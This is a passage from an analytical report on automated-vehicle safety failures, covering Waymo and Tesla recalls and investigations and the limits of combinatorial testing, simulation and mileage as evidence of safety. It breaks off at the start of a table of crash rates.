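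Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to its cars' behaviour around school buses, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November 2025. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district's lawyer wrote to NHTSA about 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

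These totals count different things. Citation totals include only incidents for which someone issued a citation, and the districts' figures cover only their own buses. Some school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, which gives outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on the company, but there are no such cameras for closed motorway lanes or flooded roads.

The totals don't show how likely a car was to pass a stopped school bus illegally. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 15 million miles during the seven weeks of the citations. If the cars met a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, they had about 3,000 encounters, and 12 citations would mean at least one failure in 250. If they met one every 50,000 miles, the figure would be at least one in 25. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had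 encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and what relevant changes had been made to the system since March 2020. With those answers, NHTSA could compare failure rates before and after the August release.

The cars behaved hazardously near children, but none of the incidents that Waymo attributed to this software problem caused a collision, so a record of only crashes would have included none of them.

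### Whether the school bus fix worked

On 30 October 2025, Waymo decided to release a software correction outside its normal update schedule. It installed the correction gradually between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way, and makes other improvements to how the cars behave near school buses. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the report, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

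Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's schools recorded five more illegal passes in November, after Waymo had told them about the updates. The installation took almost two weeks, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software, but that delay can't explain incidents in 2026.

The best documented of these took place in Austin on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes clear weather, a dry road and daylight. The school bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, who advises the car but does not drive it, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant,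 in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

This failure happened differently from the one in the recall report. The car stopped correctly and sent a sensible query, but a person hundreds of miles away gave the wrong answer. Its behaviour depended on both its own uncertainty and that person's error. Fixing the priority rule would not prevent this, but a rule that kept the car stopped whenever its own sensors detected an extended stop arm might. The human drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

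Secondary accounts can misstate the conditions an analyst needs. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the car behind the school bus, but the NTSB describes them as facing each other on opposite sides of the road. An engineer who reconstructed the scene from the news story would test the car's view of the stop arms from the wrong direction.

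On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the agency's filing, which states that "a majority" of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citations since March.

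The word "majority" shows that the fix did not end the incidents, but not how much it reduced them. Suppose 4 of 10 incidents happened in the nine weeks between mid-September and the end of the update, and 6 happened afterwards. If the later six were spread over the next 35 school weeks, the weekly rate fell from 0.44 to 0.17, a drop of about 60%. If all six happened in the about 14 school weeks before mid-March, the rate was 0.43, almost unchanged. Either pattern fits what NHTSA has published. The comparison would also depend on the size of the fleet and the number of buses it met.

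If the second pattern is right, something else may have stopped the incidents in spring, such as a later update or better instructions to remote assistants. Or cars may have kept passing stopped buses without being cited. The repair is therefore only weak evidence for Waymo's explanation. The August change may have caused many of the autumn incidents, but cars could also pass stopped school buses for other reasons.

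### Flood water on a faster road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to water too deep to drive through on a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo limits its description of the defect to "higher speed roadways", where a car may slow for a flooded lane rather than stop. A vehicle that enters deep water can lose control.

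The perception system therefore worked at least partly, and the main problem was how the car used the information. The problem was limited to faster roads, which suggests that road speed and water interacted, and that the car stopped for similar water on slower streets. Waymo doesn't state this directly or explain the difference. One plausible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, so designers have good grounds to make a car less likely to stop there. This would be harmful when the alternative is driving into deep water.

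Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after a single event. That was reasonable, because the car's records presumably showed how it had made the decision, and every car with the same software might make it again. Investigators can learn a lot about how a failure happens from one crash, but little about how often it happens.

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Such a restriction reduces exposure but leaves the weakness in place. It also depends on the company knowing where water will collect. *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its whole service in Atlanta and San Antonio in May over concerns about flooded roads. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA noted that a permanent remedy was still under development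 and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six of the entries were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs closing the entrance ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

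Despite those measures, seven more entries occurred in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones closing off the lane beside them. Waymo attributed this to the system giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A passenger in one of the cars, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), recalled the trouble starting near where "the lanes were kind of all merging".

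The phrase "and/or" covers two different failures. A car that doesn't recognise the construction zone has a perception problem and might enter it even on an empty road. A car that recognises the cones but gives more weight to another hazard has a planning problem, and it enters only when both the closed lane and the other hazard are present. For example, it may enter a closed lane to avoid crowded, merging traffic. Only the second failure is an interaction like the one in the earlier example of ice, sun and traffic. Waymo's report doesn't give the number of cars, out of the seven, that failed in each way.

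Waymo's June remedy addressed both failures. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected signs that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote assistants could do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the whole driverless fleet had the new software by 29 June.

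Reports of these entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of these eleven incidents. On 10 November, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

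According to the new recall report, 26E086, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. This update had a narrower aim than the June one, since keeping cars away from closures does not help them handle the closures they still encounter.

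California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon suspended freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second concerned places where people direct traffic by hand. Cars had failed to stay stopped for police signals, and Waymo fixed that problem before filing. Waymo had no permanent fix for the first problem, closed freeway lanes, at the end of November, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

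The later entries show that the June remedy, together with whatever Waymo did afterwards, was not enough. They don't establish that the June software worked for three months and then failed. The November count starts on 1 October, so there may also have been entries in July, August or September. The number of closed lanes that the cars met may have changed too. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November one also covers the sixth.

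### Many identical cars at one closure

Of the 24 freeway entries in the two recalls, 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. A road closure stays in place for hours, and every car in the fleet that reaches it has similar software and probably the same map, so if the first car misreads the cones, the next is likely to do the same. Waymo's report doesn't state whether the seven Bay Area cars entered at the same place, but it describes their behaviour in the same terms, which would be surprising if they had entered at seven unrelated sites.

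The clustering is a reason not to treat the 24 entries as independent evidence of how often a car fails. Seven cars that make the same mistake at the same cones may provide little more information about the cause than one car would. But seven cars are more dangerous than one, because each separately threatens the people working behind the cones.

The company can limit this kind of cluster if it notices the first entry and warns the other cars within minutes, so that they can avoid the closure. On 19 April and 18 May, either nobody noticed in time or the warning did not reach the other cars. In Phoenix in 2023, the second car reached the towed pickup within minutes, which left very little time for a human to intervene.

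### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the collision happened during normal drop-off hours, with a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, heading towards the school, and suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day, and the agency opened an investigation on 28 January.

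At least five conditions coincided here: the school, the hour, the children, the double-parked SUV and a child who ran. This combination is less rare than it would be if the conditions were independent. The start of the school day brings the first four together outside many schools on most weekday mornings. A child running out is less common, but drivers near schools are supposed to expect it.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for this setting, including how it follows speed limits near schools at drop-off time. The car's speed before the child appeared matters because no sensor can see through an SUV. Suppose a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 25 km/h, the car stops in about 7 metres. At 40 km/h, it needs more than 14 metres and would hit the child at about 28 km/h. These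 speeds are illustrative, as the opening document does not give the actual ones.

The investigation opened without a recall or an established defect, so there is no software change to judge. The crash may have been unavoidable at any reasonable speed, or the car may have failed to slow down for a situation it could recognise. The double-parked vehicles and the children were visible well before the child ran out, so the car had the information it needed to anticipate a hazard.

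### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in which the car entered an area where visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA sought to determine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly to it. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

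Despite its name, the system is level 2 driver assistance, so a human has to supervise it. A crash requires poor visibility, something in the car's path, a system that fails to slow down, and a driver who doesn't step in soon enough. The driver's failure is linked to the other conditions. Glare that blinds a camera can also dazzle the driver, and a driver may become less attentive after the system has driven well for weeks.

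We can't infer from the crashes how a driverless system would perform, since it may have other sensors and has no supervising driver. Glare, fog and dust all degrade a camera's image, so these apparently separate triggers may share one cause, as with the perception system that missed people in yellow clothing. Tesla's cars rely mainly on cameras, so one remedy, such as software that detects a degraded image and slows the car in time, might cover all three.

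### Rare combinations and common situations

The Phoenix pickup is the clearest example of a rare combination. Its conditions seldom occur together, and Waymo's explanation depends on how they interacted. But the evidence that they interacted comes from Waymo's own analysis. Nobody outside the company has shown that the old software could handle a pickup towed straight, or a stationary one at an angle.

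The school bus failure of autumn 2025 fits only half of the definition, because the combination was not rare. It has the best evidence of an interaction, between the courtesy feature and the new way of predicting intentions. But the conditions on the road were common, and after mid-September the software conditions were present throughout the fleet. A software release can make a combination that has never occurred before occur every school day. Testers should therefore have been able to find this hazard by repeating ordinary school bus encounters with each new release, provided they ran enough of them to catch an intermittent failure.

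In most of the freeway entries, the cars seem to have handled a common situation badly. Lane closures are a normal part of freeway driving, and cones and closure signs are meant to be noticed. Some of the May entries may have happened only because of an additional hazard, which would make them interactions, but heavy traffic merging beside a closed lane isn't rare either. Staying stopped for a police officer's hand signals is also an ordinary task, even though it can require a car to ignore a green light.

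The flooded road falls between these cases. Deep water on a faster road is uncommon in most places, and the car's response may have depended on both conditions. But testers can easily identify both in advance, and need only combine one kind of obstacle with a range of speed limits. In Santa Monica, the combination was common around schools, and NHTSA has not yet established whether the car handled it badly. Tesla's visibility problem is closer to a single weakness with several triggers.

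By contrast, the hazard in an earlier recall doesn't appear to have required a combination of conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers Waymo software from before November 2024 that let cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected these objects or responded to them. Chains and gates are familiar, and a tester could have checked for the problem by placing them in front of a car.

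Recall records probably overrepresent common situations, because a failure that happens repeatedly is easier to notice than one that happens once. Cameras on school buses and police at road closures also make failures there much easier to notice. A combination that occurs once in the life of a fleet might produce only one odd crash or an unreported near miss. Only a small share of these cases clearly involve rare combinations, but this is poor evidence that such combinations cause only a small share of the risk.

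## How many combinations there are, and how many can be tested

A dangerous combination appears in recall records only after a car has encountered it on the road. Engineers can look for such combinations earlier by setting up conditions in simulation or on a test track, but there are far too many combinations to test them all.

If engineers describe driving with 20 conditions, such as the road surface, the height of the sun and the density of traffic, and allow four values for each, there are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. At one minute per simulation, 1,000 computers running day and night would need about 2,100 years to test them all. With only two values per condition, the same computers could finish in under 18 hours, but the road surface could then only be dry or wet. Adding ten more two-valued conditions would raise the time to about two years.

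However, a failure may not depend on all 20 conditions. If it depends on only two, a tester needs just one test that contains the two values that cause it, whatever the other 18 are. There are 190 ways to choose two conditions and 16 ways to set each pair, which makes 3,040 pairs of values. Each test contains 190 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests.

| Conditions in the combination | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Lower limit on tests |
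| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3,040 | 190 | 16 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 1,140 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 4,845 | 256 |
| 6 | 158,760,960 | 38,760 | 4,096 |

Real test sets are larger than the lower limit because tests inevitably repeat some combinations. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that the number of tests needed may be two to three times the lower limit, and that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions. By that estimate, 500 to 770 tests would cover every combination of four values in this example, and one computer could run them in about half a day.

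### Building a covering array

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* conditions appears at least once. The number *t* is the array's strength, and testers call an array of strength 2 "pairwise". For a set of tests that falls short of this, *t*-way coverage measures how far it gets:

*t*-way coverage = (*t*-way combinations that appear in the tests) / (*t*-way combinations that are possible).

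The earlier example of ice, low sun and heavy traffic is small enough to work out by hand. Each condition is either present or absent, so there are eight full combinations. Four tests are enough to cover every combination of any two conditions. They use the four combinations of ice and low sun, with heavy traffic added to the two tests that have exactly one of those conditions.

| Test | Ice | Low sun | Heavy traffic |
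| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. There are 12 pairs of values and each test covers three, so at least four tests are needed. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give the same construction for a program that must run on two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols.

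This array has full 2-way coverage but only 50% 3-way coverage, and the four combinations it omits include ice, low sun and heavy traffic together. The system in the example failed in one minute out of ten under those three conditions and at most four times in a million minutes otherwise, so it would almost certainly pass all four tests. Swapping every "yes" and "no" produces an equally valid pairwise array that includes the dangerous combination, so whether pairwise testing finds a three-way hazard is partly luck. Only an array of strength 3, which here means all eight tests, is sure to include the dangerous combination.

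### How many conditions software failures need

The value of the method depends on how many conditions real failures require. Hardly anyone had counted them before researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began doing so in 1999. They used failure records to count the conditions needed to reproduce each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, the failure requires two conditions.

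Kuhn and colleagues compiled several such counts. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had records detailed enough to use. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In bug reports for early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, over 70% of failures needed one or two conditions and none needed more than six. The researchers also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and processing scientific data. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that a single value triggered 67% of that system's failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. They also warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs.

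Later records fit the same pattern. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) adds data from database, server and operating system software, where none of the failures involved more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* also gives six as the highest number in thousands of failure reports. NIST calls this the "interaction rule". Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six conditions can provide very strong assurance but is not guaranteed to find every defect.

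These records probably favour simple failures. A failure that needs eight conditions will rarely happen, and an engineer who can't reproduce it can't count its conditions. About two thirds of the medical recalls lacked the necessary detail, and the complicated failures may be concentrated among them. On the other hand, some failures recorded as needing six conditions may have needed fewer, because the researchers counted a condition when a browser or server report didn't make clear whether it was necessary.

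Kuhn and colleagues found that products already in use did not fail in more complicated ways than products still in development, although testing would be expected to remove the easy bugs first. They concluded that it is not safe to assume that failures in the field always come from rare combinations, and they cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of the previous model. Most of the Waymo recalls also involved ordinary situations.

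### Whether the rule applies to learned systems

The way people write programs may explain the interaction rule. SBA Research reports a count of 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions in avionics software. The number of conditions in each expression followed much the same distribution as the number of conditions behind failures in untested software. If a faulty line of code runs only when pressure is low and volume is high, the failure occurs only when both conditions hold, and programmers seldom write branches that depend on as many as seven conditions.

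A neural network has no such branches. Its output can depend on every pixel of an image at once, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a limit of six. The limit may still hold for the hand-written parts of a driving system, such as the code that decides which of two goals takes priority. But pairwise testing can miss many bugs even in hand-written planning software. Kuhn and colleagues review a study of the Remote Agent, a program that planned the actions of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Testing all pairs found over 80% of the bugs that made its plans incorrect or kept it from finding a plan, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

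There is some direct evidence about how neural networks handle combinations missing from their training data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four features, including the digit itself and the density of the ink. They then separated out the rotated images with a pair of feature values that appeared in none of the upright images. At 30 degrees, the network read 51% of those images correctly, compared with 76% of the rest. At 45 degrees, it read 18% correctly, compared with 49% of the rest.

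Missing pairs therefore helped predict where the network would fail, which suggests that coverage could help testers choose difficult tests. But covering the pairs was far from sufficient, because the network still misread about half of the covered images at 45 degrees. The relation between coverage and accuracy also disappeared when the researchers left out one of the four features. That feature came from a second network trained to compress the images, and an engineer listing conditions from experience would not include it.

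Cody and colleagues say their results refute critics who had found no correlation between coverage and a network's errors on natural images. The results answer those critics only partly, because the critics were mainly concerned with coverage of the neurons inside a network, and this experiment measured coverage of features of the data.

Nobody seems to have settled how high *t* must be for driving, and Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) call it an open question in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*. An engineer who stops at four or six conditions because other software needed no more is assuming that the same is true of the driving system, and the NIST records can't support that assumption.

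### Covering arrays in simulated driving

Several groups have nonetheless applied the method to driving software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presents a simulation tool called Sim-ATAV. The simulated test car drove down a one-way street between parked cars, towards a vehicle that had stopped for two pedestrians at a crossing. A third pedestrian stepped out between two vehicles, crossed most of the street and then turned back. The test car had one camera, a neural network to detect objects and a simple controller that braked or swerved.

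The tests varied 16 conditions: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, fog, the starting positions of two vehicles, and the pedestrian's walking speed. These conditions can be combined in about 31 billion ways, but there are only 2,562 pairs of values, and 47 tests covered every pair.

Because the controller was so simple, collisions were easy to produce. The researchers therefore looked for borderline cases, in which the car barely hit or barely missed something. They compared three methods, using 200 simulations for each, and repeated the comparison 20 times. The first method drew all 200 at random. The second ran the 47 array tests, picked the most promising ones, and then varied only the positions and speeds at random. The third started the same way but used earlier results to guide the variation. The third method came closest to the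 borderline on average, and the first did worst. In one array test, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car swerved in time. Adjusting the positions and speeds, with the same colours and models, turned this harmless error into a rear-end collision.

The comparison doesn't show how much the covering array contributed, because the two better methods also concentrated most of their simulations around promising cases and the random method did not. A fairer control would have started with 47 random tests and then concentrated in the same way. The camera-only car was also unusually prone to failure. The team later added lidar and radar in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) to search for faults that involve several sensors.

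In *ComOpT*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used a tool of the same name to test a much more complete system, version 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo. The tool starts with broad categories such as weather, road layout and the manoeuvre the car must perform. A solver then repeatedly picks the scenario that adds the most uncovered pairs. The team took the first 15 scenarios and turned each into three specific simulations with a location, traffic and exact values. If a simulation showed no problem, ComOpT added another vehicle and adjusted that vehicle's starting point so that it would reach a chosen spot just before Apollo did.

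| Simulations | Total | With any problem | With a collision or very close approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the pairwise scenarios | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| With an added vehicle | 273 | 243 | 130 |

Apollo had trouble in 39 of the first 45 simulations, so finding problems took little care in choosing combinations. The problems included failing to make simple right turns because the car had not changed lanes first, running red lights despite having enough room to stop, and mismatches between Apollo's map and the simulator's. Most of the dangerous encounters came from the added vehicle, whose position and timing the pairwise scenarios did not specify. The tests also focused on planning and control, and the simulator could send Apollo the positions of objects directly. When it did, fog or glare could not hide a pedestrian, so the tests could not find interactions between weather and perception.

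### The Graz comparison

Klück and colleagues, a group centred on Graz University of Technology in Austria, made the most informative comparison. They tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake in simulations based on Europe's official crash-avoidance tests, with up to three vehicles and two pedestrians. One set of 978 tests covered every permitted pair of values, and another of 21,418 covered every permitted triple. They also made ten random test sets and ten using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the scenarios that came closest to a crash. They distinguished five types of crash: hitting the vehicle ahead, and hitting each of the two pedestrians with either the front or the side of the car.

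| Method | Tests | Crashes, first brake | Types found | Crashes, second brake | Types found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 978 | 36 | 4 of 5 | 77 | 5 of 5 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 of 5 | 1,898 | 5 of 5 |
| Random, ten sets | 978 each | 29–52 per set | 5 of 5 over all sets | 18–49 per set | 4 of 5 over all sets |
| Genetic search, ten sets | about 1,000 each | 104–267 per set | 5 of 5 over all sets | 109–661 per set | 4 of 5 over all sets |

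The genetic search produced the most crashes per test, but many were of the same type because the algorithm keeps searching where it has already found crashes. The covering arrays produced fewer but more varied crashes. With the second brake, neither the random tests nor the genetic search produced any head-on collisions with the second pedestrian. The pairwise array produced one, and the three-way array produced 286.

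The three-way array succeeded partly because of its size. With the first brake, two of its 21,418 tests ended in a collision with the vehicle ahead, about the same rate as the random sets' one in 9,780. Size does not explain the difference for the second pedestrian, since at the array's rate the random sets would have produced about 130 head-on crashes, and they produced none. The random sets must have contained far fewer scenarios in which that crash was possible.

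A random set of 978 tests covered 80% of the pairs and 34% of the triples, while the pairwise array covered 100% and 42%. The array's advantage is mainly that it covers the fifth of the pairs that the random set missed. This is useful when a hazard lies in one of those pairs, but it only modestly improves what 978 tests can find.

The crash percentages also show why a covering array can't measure risk. With the first brake, 3.7% of the pairwise tests and 8.6% of the three-way tests ended in a crash, although the list of conditions was the same. Estimating crashes per mile requires weighting situations by how often cars encounter them, but an array gives a common situation no more weight than a rare one.

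### When the failure needs more than *t* conditions

An array of strength *t* is not guaranteed to contain every combination of more than *t* values. The Graz pairwise array contained 13% of the possible combinations of four values and 4% of those of five. In the example with 20 conditions, suppose a strength-4 array has 600 tests and a hazard occurs only when six conditions take particular values. If the array is otherwise like a random selection, the chance that at least one test contains all six values is about 14%.

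Raising the strength by one multiplies the minimum number of tests by the number of values per condition, so strength 6 would need at least 4,096 tests, and perhaps 8,000 to 12,000 in practice. A fast simulation could still run that many. On a test track, where each run might take an hour to set up, even the 600 tests would take a lot of work.

### Continuous values cut into bins

Rain, speed and distance vary continuously, but a covering array can only use a short list of values for each. Testers therefore divide each range into bins and assume one value represents its whole bin.

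Testing only one value from each bin can miss a crash, as the earlier radar example shows. In that example, a car at 100 km/h detects a slower car late on a curve and brakes in time only if the slower car is doing at least about 39 km/h. Suppose one bin runs from 25 to 50 km/h and the tester represents it by 45. The automated car passes the test and the tester marks the combination of curve and slow car as covered, but the automated car would still hit a car doing 30 km/h on the same curve.

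Narrower bins would help, but they quickly increase the number of tests needed. Going from four values per condition to eight raises the minimum for covering all combinations of four conditions from 256 tests to 4,096. Kuhn and colleagues call testing with bins "pseudoexhaustive" for this reason. A sensible compromise is to use a covering array for categories, such as the type of road user, and a guided search for continuous quantities, as Sim-ATAV does.

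### Order and timing

A row of a covering array lists which conditions hold, but not when each began. A pedestrian who steps out just before the car ahead brakes presents a different problem from one who steps out just after. Kuhn and colleagues caution that their approach may work less well for real-time software and other programs that depend on sequences of events. They describe a failure on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes.

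Testers can also cover different orders of events. For any number of events, two tests are enough to put every pair in both orders, one running the events in sequence and the other in reverse, provided that all the orders are physically possible. Covering every order of three or more events takes more tests, and the exact intervals between events vary continuously. ComOpT produced its 130 dangerous encounters by adding a vehicle, which suggests that a lot can depend on when another car arrives.

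### Impossible combinations and tests that did not happen

Some combinations are impossible, such as a left turn on a straight road without junctions. ComOpT excludes them with explicit rules, and the Graz team excluded scenarios with overlapping vehicles. Without such rules, a tool generates scenarios that can't run, and the valid pairs in them go untested.

A mistaken rule is more dangerous than a missing one because it removes a real situation from both the tests and the coverage calculation. Waymo cars in Phoenix encountered a pickup truck travelling backwards through city traffic at an angle across two lanes, a situation an engineer might reasonably have ruled out.

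A test may also fail to contain the combination the tester requested. This is a particular problem with simulators that use generative AI to produce scenes, since a request for a pedestrian on a rainy night may yield a daytime scene with no pedestrian. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate counts for the combinations requested, those that occurred, and those that occurred in a plausible run that doesn't duplicate another.

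The researchers requested 360 short drives from one such simulator, using two driving models, two durations and six descriptions of the conditions, such as fog at dawn with cyclists. Of these, 304 ran to completion and 56 ran only partly. One driving model completed 58 of its 90 longer runs. Even the 304 complete runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers did not independently check whether the generated images matched the requested conditions.

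In another set of 1,219 simulated events that looked dangerous, Cui and colleagues classified 690 as artifacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulator's map. When they chose 100 events purely for breadth of coverage, the selection contained 58 artifacts or otherwise invalid events and only 17 genuine failures of the driving system. Their method chose 99 genuine failures and no artifacts, but the evaluation favours this method because it relies on the same labels that the method uses to penalise artifacts. The 690 artifacts matter more than this result, because a coverage report that included them would greatly overstate what the tests had established.

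### One run per combination

A covering array guarantees that a combination appears in a test, but the system may not fail every time it encounters that combination. Sensor noise, small differences in software timing and the behaviour of other road users can change the outcome. Cody and colleagues note that testing each combination once may therefore be inadequate for learned models.

In the example, a one-minute test of ice, low sun and heavy traffic together has a 90% chance of passing, so finding that hazard reliably takes about 30 tests. Repeating every test in the eight-test array 30 times is easy for three conditions, at 240 tests in total, but much harder for 20 conditions.

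Larger arrays provide some repetition. In a 600-test array for 20 conditions with four values each, each triple of values appears about nine times on average, while the other 17 conditions vary. Nine tests would reveal a failure that happens in one of every ten encounters about 61% of the time. They would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 encounters, and the coverage figure would be the same for both failures.

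### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage is the share of combinations in the engineers' own list that have been tested, so it can reach 100% even if a decisive condition has the same value in every test. The Graz team acknowledge that their list described only the vehicles and pedestrians and left out the road. Waymo could have tested its cars around school buses in July 2025 with every combination of weather, road layout and traffic and found nothing wrong, because the software release it later blamed did not come out until August. The failure in Austin the following January depended on a remote assistant's wrong answer, which would not appear on a list of road conditions.

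A 21st condition with four values adds 320 pairs to the original 3,040, but covering them takes few extra tests, so engineers have good reason to list many conditions. However, a covering array only combines the values they list, so they can't use it to find conditions they have missed. Driving on public roads has the advantage that cars will also meet conditions nobody listed.

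## What miles driven show about conditions not yet met

Cars on public roads meet conditions about as often as they occur, so mileage, unlike a covering array, can support an estimate of risk. Mileage is much weaker evidence about conditions that the cars have rarely or never met.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives *N* miles without a certain kind of crash. If such crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, then

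P(no crash in *N* miles) = e^(−*rN*).

This probability falls to 5% when *rN* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A fleet whose true rate was 3/*N* or higher would therefore have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. Statisticians call 3/*N* an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence, and call the shortcut the rule of three. A million miles without a crash supports the claim that the rate is below three per million miles, but not that it is below one per million, because a fleet with a rate of exactly one per million would have a clean million miles 37% of the time.

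In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used this calculation to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h), would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the 3 to 4.74 and the distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only set an upper limit on it, the fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

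Many researchers concluded that driving could never provide enough evidence. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) treated it as long established that nobody could drive the necessary billions of miles for every new vehicle or software update. The arithmetic still holds, but fleets now have far more than 100 cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million three months earlier. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the company would drive another 275 million in less than a year and a half.

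### What the mileage can now settle

Detecting a difference in the rate of an outcome takes fewer miles when the outcome is common or the difference is large. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, which was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. By mid-2026, the driverless mileage was enough to do the same for serious injuries.

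| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
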